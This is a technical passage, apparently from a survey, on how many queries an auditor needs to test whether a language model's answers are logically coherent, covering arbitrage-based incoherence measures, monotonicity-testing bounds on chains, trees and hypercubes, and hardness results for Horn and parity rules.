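### How far probabilities are from coherent

When answers are probabilities, the size of each correction matters as well as the number of corrections. Suppose a hundred statements form fifty separate pairs, and in each pair the first statement implies the second. The table compares three sets of answers. Each number in the last three columns is the smallest that any repair can achieve, so the columns may use different repairs.

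| Probabilities of premise and conclusion | Checks that fail | Answers that must change | Largest change needed | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at 0.90 and 0.70, the rest coherent | 2% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| All fifty pairs at 0.90 and 0.70 | 100% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All fifty pairs at 0.71 and 0.70 | 100% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The share of answers that must change is the same for the second and third sets, although the errors in the third would hardly matter to most users. The largest change needed can be the same for one bad pair as for fifty. An auditor who reports only one of these numbers should therefore say which.

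The largest change needed equals the arbitrage profit, which is the most an arbitrageur can be sure of gaining when the tickets bought and sold add up to at most one. In the first two rows, the arbitrageur sells the model half a ticket on a premise at 0.90 and buys half a ticket on its conclusion at 0.70. This guarantees a gain of 0.10, the same as the largest change needed. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) established that distance measures and Dutch-book measures of incoherence coincide, and Andrews and Sarkar and Dragonevskiy give short proofs for this pair of measures.

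The proofs treat the problem as a game. The arbitrageur chooses bets to maximize its average profit, and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over possible worlds to minimize it. By the minimax theorem, the average profit under best play is the same whoever chooses first. If the arbitrageur chooses first, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst world for those bets, so the average profit equals the guaranteed profit. If the opponent chooses first, the arbitrageur puts the whole stake on the statement whose price differs most from its probability under the chosen distribution, and gains that difference on average. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible. This minimized difference is the most that any single probability has to change to make the model's probabilities coherent.

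If all the rules are implications between single statements, the arbitrage profit is half the largest drop in probability from a premise to its conclusion. We can repair the answers with changes no larger than this by giving each statement the highest probability found among itself and the statements that imply it, subtracting half the largest drop, and replacing any negative result with zero. But the arbitrage profit is difficult to bound by sampling because one pair among millions can determine it. Even a sample in which every check passes gives almost no information about the profit for the whole set.

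A sample of statements gives the auditor a lower bound on arbitrage profit. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, this profit cannot fall when the auditor adds events, because the arbitrageur need not bet on the new ones. The share of answers that must change, however, can fall. The model that accepted "sparrow" but denied "bird" and "animal" had to change one answer in three. If the auditor adds 97 unrelated statements that the model answers coherently, the model has to change only one in a hundred. Arbitrage profits are also hard to compare across language models unless the models answered the same questions.

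Dragonevskiy shows that restricting the size of the bets also gives a lower bound. For the earlier model that gives each of the ten teams a 0.5 chance of winning, bets on any two teams guarantee no profit. Bets on three guarantee about 0.17 per unit staked, bets on five 0.3, and bets on all ten 0.4. The vertex-cover result does not hold here because the network has rules other than implications between single statements. No pair of answers fails a check, yet the model must change at least eight of the ten answers to become coherent, for example by keeping 0.5 for two teams and giving the others zero.

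The guaranteed profit equals the average change needed if the bets are limited differently. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) caps the stake on each statement instead of the total stake. With a hundred statements, the cap on each is 0.01. In the table, this average would distinguish the model with one bad pair from the model with fifty.

Kato also warns against treating the average change as a measure of calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for instance, events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70 percent of the time. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model always predicts correctly whether it will rain, giving "rain" a probability of 1 or 0. When asked separately about "no rain", it always gives a probability of 0.5. Both series of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities sum to 1.5 or 0.5 every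 day, and the average change needed is 0.25.

All these distances treat a change from 0.50 to 0.51 as equal to a change from 0.001 to 0.011, though the second multiplies a risk by eleven. Hess and Levine consider other measures, including binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. Under that divergence, the second change is about eighty times as large as the first, so this measure may suit an audit of rare side effects better.

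## How many queries single-premise implications require

Computer scientists would call a belief function monotone if it passes every implication check, and in a network with no other logical relations such a function is coherent. They have worked on monotonicity testing since 1998 and have found testers for arbitrary networks, as well as testers that need fewer queries on networks with certain structures. All of these testers compare answers two at a time, which is not enough to check rules with two premises. Distance from coherence here means the share of answers that must change to make the function coherent.

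### Drawing statements instead of implications

An auditor who draws implications at random gets only one check from every two queries, which is slow when failures are rare.

The general tester of Fischer and colleagues gets many more checks from the same number of queries. It is easiest to describe for a two-sided network, in which N statements appear only as premises and another N only as conclusions:

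1. Draw 2√(N/epsilon) premises at random and equally many conclusions, and query the model about all of them.
2. Find every known implication from a drawn premise to a drawn conclusion, and compare the two answers.
3. Reject if any of these checks fails, and accept otherwise.

With a million premises, a million conclusions and epsilon at 1 percent, the auditor draws 20,000 statements from each side. An epsilon-far set of graded answers needs at least 20,000 corrections, so it contains at least half as many disjoint contradictory pairs, or 10,000. The auditor has about a 2 percent chance of drawing any given premise or any given conclusion, and so about a 0.04 percent chance of drawing both members of a pair. On average the sample contains about 4 of the 10,000 pairs, and the chance that it misses them all is about e^(−4), or 2 percent.

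These figures are cautious. No statement in a two-sided network is both a premise and a conclusion, so the number of disjoint pairs equals the number of corrections, as it does for yes-or-no answers. That gives at least 20,000 pairs. The sample includes about 8 of them on average, and the chance of missing them all is below 0.1 percent.

The tester works for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday: 23 people form 253 pairs. Here, 20,000 premises and 20,000 conclusions form 400 million pairs, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of being one of the 10,000 contradictory pairs. Doubling the number of queries quadruples the number of pairs, so the number of queries needed grows with the square root of the network's size. A network a hundred times larger requires only ten times as many queries.

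Most networks are not two-sided. For example, "bird" is a conclusion from "sparrow" and a premise for "animal". Fischer and colleagues handle this by making two copies of every statement, one as a premise and one as a conclusion. They link the premise copy of A to the conclusion copy of B whenever A implies B, directly or through a chain, and both copies keep the model's answer to the original statement. Because the copied network has twice as many statements, a belief function that is epsilon-far in the original may be only epsilon/2-far in the copy, so the auditor runs the tester with epsilon/2. For a million statements and epsilon at 1 percent, the auditor draws about 28,300 statements for each side.

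Since the two copies share an answer, a single sample can serve as both. If graded answers are epsilon-far, they contain at least 5,000 disjoint contradictory pairs, and an auditor who queries 28,300 statements and checks every implication among them again catches about 4 of these pairs. Yes-or-no answers that are epsilon-far contain at least 10,000 such pairs, so 20,000 queries are enough to catch about 4. In the earlier example, where 10,000 of 100 million implications fail, the auditor needs about 17,300 queries for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure, compared with 60,000 when drawing each implication separately.

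### When drawing implications is cheaper

The one advantage of drawing implications is that the number of queries required does not depend on N. Let c be the number of implications, including chained ones, divided by the number of statements. If graded answers are epsilon-far from coherent, a random implication fails with probability at least epsilon/(2c). To catch four failures on average, the auditor must draw 8c/epsilon implications, which takes 16c/epsilon queries. Drawing statements catches as many on average with √(8N/epsilon) queries. The table compares the two methods for epsilon at 1 percent.

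| Implications per statement (c) | Queries if the auditor draws implications | Queries if the auditor draws statements, N = 1 million | Queries if the auditor draws statements, N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 28,300 | 283,000 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 28,300 | 283,000 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 28,300 | 283,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,600,000 | 28,300 | 283,000 |

Drawing implications takes fewer queries as long as c is below √(epsilon × N/32), which is about 18 for a million statements and about 177 for 100 million. In the last row, drawing implications would take more queries than asking the model about each of a million statements once.

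Both methods check about 8c/epsilon implications and differ only in how many queries they need. With c at 100, each checks about 80,000 implications. Drawing these separately takes 160,000 queries, while a random sample of 28,300 statements contains about 80,000 linked pairs. With c at 1, the same sample contains only 800 linked pairs, and most of its answers can't be used in a check because no other statement in the sample implies them or follows from them.

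These query counts leave out the computation needed to consult the network of implications. *Streaming Algorithms for Monotonicity Testing* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all work on the subject does the same, and studies networks too large to store. A million statements can have up to about 500 billion implications. The paper's algorithm has all the yes-or-no answers but reads the list of implications in order, using memory roughly proportional to the number of statements. For N statements, it estimates the distance from coherence to within any chosen percentage in about √N passes through the list, or somewhat more than a thousand for a million statements. Much of this work goes into chained implications, because deciding whether A implies B may require following a long path. The paper shows that a method with substantially fewer passes would also improve on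 the best known streaming algorithm for finding out whether such a path exists. For a very dense network, the computation may therefore take more resources than the queries.

### Narrow networks, trees and chains

For some shapes of network, including sparse and narrow ones, the number of queries does not grow with N. In a sparse network, drawing implications takes the same number of queries at any size if c stays fixed. A network is narrow if its width is small, where width is the size of the largest set of statements none of which implies another. If an auditor asks whether each of five rivers will rise above various heights, the width is five, however many heights the questions cover. Fischer and colleagues prove that when yes-or-no answers are epsilon-far from coherent, the failed checks make up at least about epsilon²/width of all possible pairs of statements, so drawing 2 × width/epsilon²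 implications is enough. For the five rivers, at two queries per implication, this means 2,000 queries with epsilon at 10 percent and 200,000 with epsilon at 1 percent.

A direct argument gives a much better bound for a single river. If the yes-or-no answers are 1 percent away from coherent, then the number of disjoint contradictory pairs is at least 1 percent of the number of heights. Each pair has a yes at some height and a no at a lower one. The first group is the higher half of the yes answers in these pairs, and the second is the lower half of the no answers. Every yes in the first group lies above every no in the second and so contradicts it. Each group contains at least 0.5 percent of all heights. A random sample of 800 heights has about a 2 percent chance of missing a given group, so it finds a contradiction at least 96 percent of the time, even if there are a billion heights.

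Trees also allow a constant number of queries. In a simple taxonomy, each category has one immediate parent, and anything in the category is also in the parent. For yes-or-no answers, Fischer and colleagues draw 4/epsilon categories at random. Whenever the model answers no to one of them, they draw another 4/epsilon from the categories beneath it and reject if the model answers yes to any of these. For example, if the model answers no when asked whether the creature is a bird, the auditor asks about sparrows, finches and other kinds of bird. An epsilon-far model must have many categories with a no answer and many yes answers beneath them, because otherwise a small number of corrections would make its answers coherent. The total is about 16/epsilon² queries, regardless of N. That is 1,600 with epsilon at 10 percent but 160,000 with epsilon at 1 percent, far more than the square-root tester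 needs for a million statements.

Another of their testers needs fewer queries for large trees when epsilon is small, and it also handles graded answers. Before querying the model, the auditor splits the tree by removing a statement chosen so that no remaining piece has more than half of the statements. The auditor then splits each piece in the same way until no statements are left, which takes at most twenty rounds for a million statements. To examine a randomly drawn statement, the auditor queries it along with every statement whose removal split a piece containing it, and compares all of these answers.

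Suppose "sparrow" at 0.9 contradicts "animal" at 0.5, and the splitting separated them by removing "bird". The model's answer for "bird" must be below 0.9, which contradicts "sparrow", or above 0.5, which contradicts "animal", or both. Examining at least one of the two statements will therefore reveal a failed check, and the same is true of every contradictory pair. Fischer and colleagues examine 4/epsilon random statements. If epsilon is 1 percent, that means 400 examinations of at most 20 queries each, or at most 8,000 queries in all. A tree with a thousand times as many statements would need only about ten more queries per examination.

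This logarithmic growth is unavoidable for graded answers, even on a single chain. Suppose the correct probability that a river reaches a given height falls steadily as the height rises. The model's answers are correct except that, within every run of 2L consecutive heights, the first L answers are swapped with the last L. Half of all the answers must change to restore coherence. But checks on heights more than 2L apart never fail, and only one in 2L checks on neighbouring heights fails. The auditor has a good chance of seeing a failure only by comparing heights about L apart, and L is unknown. With a million heights, L could be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to several hundred thousand, so the auditor has to cover about twenty scales.

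This example does not rule out a cleverer tester that uses earlier answers or the exact values it sees, but a separate proof by Eldar Fischer does. *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* (2013) explains that he first showed that any tester for such a chain can be converted into one that only compares answers with each other, and then that comparisons alone require a logarithmic number of queries. In *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line*, Belovs (2018) showed that for small epsilon the number is proportional to log(epsilon × N)/epsilon. Belovs also considered models that use only r different grades, and proved a lower bound of about log r, apart from a log log r factor, which is nearly the best possible. A model that answers in whole percentages has 101 grades, so the length of the chain soon stops affecting how many queries are needed.

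A new tester by Yoshida suits the many networks that are neither trees nor narrow but still have few immediate implications per statement. It draws a sample of immediate implications and two samples of statements, one to act as premises and one as conclusions. If many immediate implications fail, the first sample contains one of them. If only a few fail, large groups of premises contradict large groups of conclusions, as they do for the single river, so the auditor can draw any member of the opposite group instead of a given premise's one partner.

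The number of queries is proportional to m^(1/3)/epsilon^(2/3), where m is the number of immediate implications. If m grows in proportion to N, a network a thousand times larger needs ten times as many queries, whereas the square-root tester needs 32 times as many. Yoshida also proves that on some networks of this kind no non-adaptive tester can use substantially fewer queries.

### Statements described by features

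Some sets of statements are so large that even √N queries are too many. Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide which patients to screen, based on which of n risk factors each patient has. Each combination of factors has a statement saying that a patient with exactly those factors should be screened. With 30 factors, there are more than a billion statements. If an additional risk factor never removes the reason for screening, each statement implies every statement about a patient with the same factors and more. Computer scientists call this order the hypercube, and have studied it more than any other.

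In 1998 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser, Eric Lehman and Dana Ron proposed testing monotonicity by comparing only neighbours, pairs of patients who differ in a single factor. According to *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (Belovs and Blais, 2015), this takes a number of queries proportional to n/epsilon. Comparing neighbours works well on the hypercube because so many routes connect any two linked statements that the failures cannot all be confined to a few links. It can work poorly on a chain, where a single failed link can accompany hundreds of necessary corrections.

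Later testers compare patients who differ in several risk factors. The best, which Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra published in 2015, needs about √n/epsilon² queries, apart from logarithmic terms. For 30 risk factors and epsilon at 1 percent, that is about 55,000, whereas the earlier tester's n/epsilon is 3,000. If we ignore constants and logarithmic terms, the later tester needs fewer queries only with more than 10,000 risk factors. Both testers use the structure to save many queries, since the square-root tester would need about 650,000 for the same billion statements.

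All these testers are non-adaptive, and for ten years it was unclear whether an adaptive tester could use far fewer than √n queries. Belovs and Blais proved a lower bound of n^(1/4) for adaptive testers, and a 2017 result raised it to n^(1/3). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) almost closed the gap in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries*. They prove that for any constant c above zero, every tester, adaptive or not, needs on the order of n^(1/2−c) queries to detect belief functions at a certain constant distance from coherence, which depends on c.

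The proof describes two kinds of belief function, one coherent and the other far from coherent, that an auditor can hardly tell apart. Both sort patients into a huge number of groups according to hidden conditions. To belong to a group, a patient must have every factor on one list of about √n factors, none of the factors on a second list, and so on through several levels. The coherent kind gives all patients in a group the same answer. In the incoherent kind, the answer in each group depends on one secret factor, and in about half of the groups adding that factor changes a yes to a no.

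The auditor can detect the difference only by asking about two patients in the same group who differ in the secret factor. But changing many more than √n factors almost always moves a patient into another group. Each query therefore tests only about √n of the n factors, so testing them all takes about √n queries.

The earlier, weaker bounds came from similar constructions with one or two levels. An auditor could defeat those by learning which factors a group's conditions ignored and then changing many of these factors at once. Adding levels did not help as long as each group had its own secret factor, because the auditor could try the same set of factors in many groups and would probably hit one group's secret factor. Chen and colleagues used the same secret factor in every group, so the auditor learns nothing by trying the same factors again. Two levels then give a bound of about n^(1/3),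 four levels n^(2/5) and six levels n^(3/7), and the exponent approaches 1/2 as levels are added.

Each extra level also brings the incoherent belief functions closer to coherence, so the result did not rule out a faster tester for some fixed distance, such as 0.1 percent. A month later, *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* removed this weakness with a procedure that computes each answer of a new belief function from many answers of the original. Coherent functions stay coherent, and slightly incoherent ones end up at a fixed distance from coherence, which can be as large as about 35 percent. The greatest possible distance is 50 percent, because always answering yes and always answering no are both coherent, and one of them agrees with at least half of any model's answers. Even an auditor who only wants to detect gross incoherence therefore needs nearly √n queries in the worst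 case.

An auditor therefore loses little in the worst case by fixing all the queries in advance. Adaptive queries can still help with some kinds of model. Belovs and Blais consider a model that adds up weighted risk factors, none of them much heavier than the rest, and recommends screening when the total passes a threshold. Their tester finds one patient whom the model would screen and one whom it would not. It then repeatedly queries the model on a random patient between the two, narrowing the gap until the screened and unscreened patients differ in only one factor, and checks whether that factor changes the answer in the right direction. This takes about log n queries, while non-adaptive testers need nearly √n for the same kind of model. A language model may not decide this way, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

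Testing on the hypercube takes more queries when the model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If a model uses r grades, every tester needs at least about n or r² queries, whichever is smaller, according to a bound cited in *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (2020). For whole percentages, r² is about 10,000, so this minimum grows in proportion to n for up to 10,000 factors. If each factor has m levels, such as age bands or doses, the lower bound for finely graded answers rises to about n × log m/epsilon. These bounds all give every combination of factors equal weight. When the auditor must measure distance under an unknown distribution of patients, *Testable Testing* (2026) shows that non-adaptive testers can need a number of queries exponential in the fourth root of n.

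### How far the square root can be improved

The square-root tester works for every network, but many networks can be tested with fewer queries. Fischer and colleagues also constructed networks that are hard to test, by packing many large sets of possible contradictions into one network. On these, non-adaptive testers of yes-or-no answers need at least N^(b/log log N) queries for some constant b. This grows faster than any power of log N but more slowly than any fixed root of N, such as the tenth root. For adaptive testers, their lower bound is only log N/log log N. This left a very wide gap between the lower bounds and the √N upper bound, which remains for yes-or-no answers on general networks.

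For graded answers, Yoshida has almost closed the gap, at least for non-adaptive testers. In a paper of February 2026, revised in July, he constructs networks on which such testers need on the order of N^(1/2−δ)/√epsilon queries, for any positive δ. The bound holds even for testers that may sometimes reject a coherent belief function. It requires graded answers because the construction uses small differences in confidence to control exactly which implications fail, and yes-or-no answers cannot express those differences.

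Therefore, if an auditor asks for probabilities and fixes the queries in advance, no method can improve on the square-root query count for every network. The auditor can use fewer queries only when the shape of the particular network allows it. For yes-or-no answers, a general method that needs far fewer queries may still exist.

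## How the logical form of the rules changes the number of queries

The square-root tester works for every network in which each rule has a single premise. On these networks, the number of queries needed can grow with the number of statements, N, but more slowly than N itself. If the rules only link statements that mean the same thing, a few hundred queries are enough however large N is. If some rules have two premises, so that A and B together imply C, there are networks on which every tester must query a fixed fraction of the N statements. Distance from coherence is again the share of answers that must change.

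### Statements that mean the same thing

Paraphrases imply each other, so a coherent model gives all of them the same answer. The network then splits into separate classes of equivalent statements. To test the model, the auditor draws a statement at random from all N, draws another at random from the same class, and compares the two answers.

The answers differ with a probability at least as large as the distance from coherence. Suppose a class has s statements, and m of them have the less common answer. The cheapest repair switches those m answers, which is a share m/s of the class. The auditor sees a difference when one draw has the less common answer and the other has the more common one:

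chance that the answers differ = 2 × (m/s) × (1 − m/s) ≥ m/s

The inequality holds because the more common answer makes up at least half of the class. The auditor samples each class with probability proportional to its size, so averaging over the classes gives the failure rate on the left side and the distance on the right. The same bound holds for graded answers, because whatever grade is drawn first, the next draw matches it with probability at most the share of the most common grade.

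If 299 such pairs all agree, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the distance is below 1 percent. This takes 598 queries, whether the network has a million statements or a billion.

The result depends on how the auditor draws the pairs. Comparing only neighbours on a list of paraphrases can hide errors, as it did for the river heights. Drawing evenly from all equivalent pairs can also hide them, because large classes contain most of the pairs. For example, one class of 1,000 consistent answers has 499,500 pairs. If the network also has 500 classes of two statements, and the model contradicts itself in each, only 0.1 percent of all pairs fail, although the distance is 25 percent.

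The auditor can treat a statement and its negation in the same way, by reversing one of the answers before comparing them. In their work on constraint satisfaction problems, Chen and colleagues identified every kind of rule for which a constant number of queries is enough. For yes-or-no rules about two statements, a constant number is enough if and only if no rule allows exactly three of the four combinations of answers. The rule that a sparrow is a bird allows exactly three, because it forbids only answering yes to "sparrow" and no to "bird". Some networks of such rules therefore need more queries as they grow.

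### One broken rule among millions

With single-premise implications, a belief function that is far from coherent must contain many disjoint contradictory pairs. But with rules about three statements, a model can break just one rule and still need to change a fixed fraction of its answers to become coherent.

Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005) proved this in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test* for parity rules, which require an even number of the statements in a group to be true. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol each vote yes or no on a motion, then either none or two of the statements "Ann and Bob disagree", "Bob and Carol disagree" and "Ann and Carol disagree" are true. If a model answers yes to all three, those answers are enough to show that it is incoherent.

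To build a hard network, they first draw long parity rules at random, with each statement in seven of them. Two things are then very likely:

- No rule follows from the others, so for each rule there is a set of answers that breaks it and no other.
- The network is an expander. For any small enough set of statements, at least two rules contain exactly one statement from the set.

Suppose a model's answers break exactly one rule, and we try to repair them by switching a small set of answers. If a parity rule contains exactly one switched answer, the switch breaks the rule if it held before and fixes it if it didn't. At least two rules contain exactly one switched answer, so the switch changes whether each of them holds. A successful repair must change this for only the broken rule, so no small repair can work.

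Any of the rules could be the broken one, and checking them one by one would take far too long, but parity rules can be added together. If an even number of A, B and C are true, and an even number of C, D and E are true, then an even number of A, B, D and E are true, because C cancels. Answers that break exactly one of the original rules also break the sum. If an auditor could add thousands of rules and have nearly every statement cancel, a few queries would check them all. Expansion prevents this, because the sum of any large group of rules still contains a fixed fraction of all the statements. An auditor who can't query that many statements can check only a small share of the rules, and will probably miss the broken one.

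Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because the auditor learns nothing about whether a parity rule holds until it has the answers for every statement in the rule. Ben-Sasson and colleagues also prove that an auditor gains nothing by accepting some risk of rejecting coherent models. They then add new statements to split the long rules into rules about three statements each, and show that the network stays hard to test.

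Their theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and it gives no useful bound at any realistic size. They did not try to optimise the constants. In their proof, each of the long rules contains about 7 × 10^50 statements, and even before the splitting step the proof shows only that the auditor must query about one statement in 10^26. For a network of a million statements, the theorem doesn't show that the auditor needs even one query. Much smaller networks may well be hard too, but this proof doesn't establish it.

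Parity rules can also be easy to test if the network contains enough of them. Suppose 1,414 people vote on a motion, which gives about a million statements of the form "these two people disagree", and the network includes the parity rule for every group of three people. If the auditor draws three people at random and asks about all three pairs, the chance of finding a broken rule is at least the model's distance from coherence. This is because the model's answers about any one person, say Ann, divide everyone else into those who disagree with her and those who don't. This division gives a coherent answer for every pair, and its answer for Bob and Carol differs from the model's only if the rule for Ann, Bob and Carol is broken. If Ann is chosen at random, the expected share of pairs with different answers is at most the chance of finding a broken rule. For at least one person, then, changing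 no more than that share of the model's answers makes them coherent.

For these voters, 299 checks with no violations, or 897 queries, are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the distance is below 1 percent. Each statement appears in 1,412 rules, and most of the rules follow from others. Daniel Spielman suggested in his thesis that a system of parity rules may need many such redundant rules to be testable, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues made his argument precise.

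### From parity rules to rules with two premises

Few auditors will have a network of parity rules, but rules of the form "A and B imply C", called Horn rules, are common. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida's *Testing Assignments of Boolean CSPs* (2012) shows that Horn rules can be as hard to test as parity rules, by translating each parity rule into twelve Horn rules.

The translation gives every statement a partner with the opposite meaning, so "Ann and Bob disagree" gets the partner "Ann and Bob agree". There are three pairs of voters, and if we know whether each of two pairs agrees, we can work out whether the third does. For example, if Ann and Bob disagree, and Bob and Carol disagree, then Ann and Carol agree. Any of the three pairs can be in the conclusion, and each conclusion pair has four combinations of premises, which makes twelve rules. The belief function for the new network gives each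 partner the opposite of the original statement's answer, so each query in the new network takes one query in the old one.

Horn rules cannot forbid a model from answering yes to both "agree" and "disagree", or no to both. A model that answers yes to everything obeys all twelve rules. The new network might therefore allow small repairs that the old one did not. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida prove that it does not. Suppose a small repair gives some statements the same answer as their partners. If the answers about Ann and Bob are both yes, the twelve rules force each of the other two pairs of voters to have matching answers. If they are both no, at least one of the other pairs must also have two no answers. So no parity rule contains exactly one statement that matches its partner. But there are few such statements, and expansion guarantees that for any small set of statements, some parity rule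 contains exactly one of them. The repair must therefore give every statement the opposite answer to its partner, which would make it a small repair of the original parity rules, but those rules have no small repair.

For Horn rules, the lower bound on the number of queries is linear. It holds for adaptive testers, for testers that may sometimes reject a coherent model, and when all statements count equally. It also holds when answers can be probabilities. Suppose a model answers only 0 or 1, and a repair makes its answers coherent by changing some of them to intermediate values. The repaired probabilities come from a mixture of possible worlds that all agree with the unchanged answers, so any one of those worlds is a yes-or-no repair that changes no more answers.

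An auditor who already has all the answers can check every Horn rule by computer in a single pass. The only difficulty is choosing which answers to request.

### Where the boundary lies

A majority vote among possible worlds shows how two-premise rules differ from the easier kinds. The vote takes any three possible worlds and gives each statement the answer it has in at least two of them. If every rule concerns only two statements, the result is another possible world. At most one of the three worlds differs from the result on any given statement, so for each rule, at least one world agrees with the result on both statements. That world obeys the rule, so the result does too.

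A majority vote can break a two-premise rule, such as "A and B imply C", even when every world satisfies it. Suppose only A is true in one world, only B is true in another, and A, B and C are all true in a third. The vote then makes A and B true and C false.

Chen and colleagues show that this kind of voting determines whether the number of queries can grow more slowly than N. It can if some voting procedure always produces a possible world; otherwise, some networks require a fixed fraction of all the answers. The procedure may combine more than three worlds, but it must agree with the rest whenever at most one world differs. This part of their result covers testers that never reject a coherent belief function, and it allows rules to mention auxiliary statements that the auditor can't ask about. For answers with more than two grades, they leave open whether the same condition applies without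 such statements. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida had already settled the yes-or-no case, although some of their lower bounds depend on giving statements unequal weights.

By this criterion, some rules about three statements are easier than Horn rules, such as the rule that "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies" can't all be true. The auditor can combine four worlds by marking a statement true when it is true in at least three of them, and the result never breaks an exclusion of this kind or a single-premise implication. In a network with only these two kinds of rule, an epsilon-far belief function contains at least epsilon × N/3 disjoint sets of three statements for which no coherent belief function gives the same three answers. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida's tester queries a random sample of statements and checks whether it contains such a set.

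With a million statements and epsilon at 1 percent, about 97,000 queries give a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. A thousand times as many statements would require only a hundred times as many queries. This advantage disappears if the network also links statements to their negations, because excluding A, B and "not C" together is the same as requiring that A and B imply C.

### Networks that escape the linear bound

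Even two-premise rules are easier to test when the network is shaped like a tree, with each statement the conclusion of at most one rule and a premise in at most one. Bhattacharyya and Yoshida's tester for such networks queries a random sample and looks for a statement answered yes that a chain of rules connects to a later statement answered no. These two answers can be consistent, because the model may have answered no to another premise of a rule along the chain. The tester therefore queries a statement halfway along the chain and keeps a half that still runs from a yes to a no. It repeats this until only one rule is left, then queries that rule's other premise and rejects if the answer is also yes.

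The number of starting statements grows with the square root of N, as it does for single-premise implications. With a million statements and epsilon at 1 percent, the auditor starts from about 17,300 statements and needs up to 21 more queries for each, or at most about 380,000 in total. That is about 38 percent of N, but with a billion statements the total is less than 2 percent. The hard networks are very different from trees, because even their least connected statements are each the conclusion of four rules and a premise in eight.

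Neither Ben-Sasson and colleagues nor Bhattacharyya and Yoshida analyse the rules of medicine, law or any other real subject, so it remains open how closely real subjects resemble the hard cases. BeliefBank doesn't resemble them, because all its rules have a single premise. Real subjects also tend to be redundant, as when a doctor can reach the same diagnosis from several different sets of findings, and redundancy made the voting network easy to test. On the other hand, one symptom can count toward many diagnoses, so a medical network is unlikely to be a tree. The linear bound is therefore weak evidence that a real audit would need hundreds of thousands of queries, but an auditor whose network has two-premise rules can't rely on the square-root guarantee.

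Sometimes the auditor can remove a premise by vouching for it, as with the rule that birds have feet in the Macaw example. If every rule has at most one premise that the auditor can't vouch for, the square-root tester applies to the whole network.

### Comparing the model with a written reference

An auditor can avoid the linear bound if someone first writes down a complete set of coherent answers. The auditor then draws 299 statements at random, asks the model about each, and compares its answers with this reference. If they all match, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model disagrees with the reference on less than 1 percent of the statements. Changing the answers that disagree would make the model coherent, so its distance from coherence is also below 1 percent. This works for any number of statements and for rules of any form.

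This does not contradict the lower bounds, because a tester has to accept every coherent belief function, while this comparison accepts only models close to one reference. A perfectly coherent model with different opinions would fail it, so a mismatch is not evidence of incoherence. The method therefore suits developers who supply a reference for their own model. The reference has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be true. The developer must commit to it before the auditor draws the sample, because otherwise the developer could match it to the 299 sampled answers and ignore the rest.

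Writing the reference may take more queries than auditing the model against it. If all the rules are implications, with any number of premises, the developer can list some basic statements and have a program add everything that follows from them. Answering yes to exactly the statements on the resulting list is coherent, because whenever all the premises of a rule are on the list, so is its conclusion. The program takes roughly as many steps as there are premises and conclusions in all the rules, and it can check any exclusion rules at the end, all without querying the model. But the developer also has to choose basic statements that lead to the answers the model gives, and in the worst case this means asking the model about all one million statements. The developer only has to do this once, and every later auditor needs only 299 queries until the model changes.

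When the model's answers are probabilities, the developer should write the reference as a distribution, such as a list of a thousand possible worlds with weights. A bare list of probabilities would be much harder to verify, because deciding whether it is coherent is NP-complete. The auditor could count an answer as matching if it is within 0.05 of the reference. If all 299 sampled answers match, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that more than 99 percent of the model's answers are within 0.05 of a coherent set.

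A proof of proximity is a version of this idea that requires less reading, because the tester reads only a few symbols of the object and a few of a written proof. *Sound 3-Query PCPPs Are Long* (Ben-Sasson, Harsha and colleagues, 2009) describes proofs that need only three queries in total. If a circuit can decide the property from the full set of answers, the proof is longer than the circuit by a factor of only a power of log N. The hard parity networks have small circuits, so they have short proofs.

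The drawback is that each test may have only a small chance of detecting a bad object. With very long proofs, a test can reject with probability at least equal to the distance. For some properties, however, any three-query test with a proof of less than exponential length rejects with probability at most about one third, even when the distance is close to one half. An auditor of a language model has little reason to accept this trade-off, because reading the whole reference takes only computing time. Each query can then be compared directly with the reference, which detects a disagreement with probability equal to the rate at which disagreements occur.

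### When the rules are the model's own beliefs

So far the auditor has known the rules and tested the model's answers against them. In a different problem, the rules come from the model. For example, the auditor asks what follows from a contract being void, and the model replies with a rule it accepts. The auditor wants to know whether all the rules the model accepts can be true at once. Each query names a statement and returns one rule about it, and no statement appears in more than a fixed number of rules. The distance is now the number of rules the model would have to drop for the rest to be consistent, as a share of the largest number the network of rules could contain.

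The table gives the number of queries needed in the worst case for a fixed epsilon, and it shows that this change reverses some of the results.

| Kind of rule | Testing answers against known rules | Testing whether the model's rules can all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements have opposite answers | Constant | About √N |
| Any rules about two statements | More than constant, at most about √N | At least √N, at most slightly more |
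| Two premises imply a conclusion | A fixed fraction of N | Constant |
| An even number of three statements are true | A fixed fraction of N | A fixed fraction of N |

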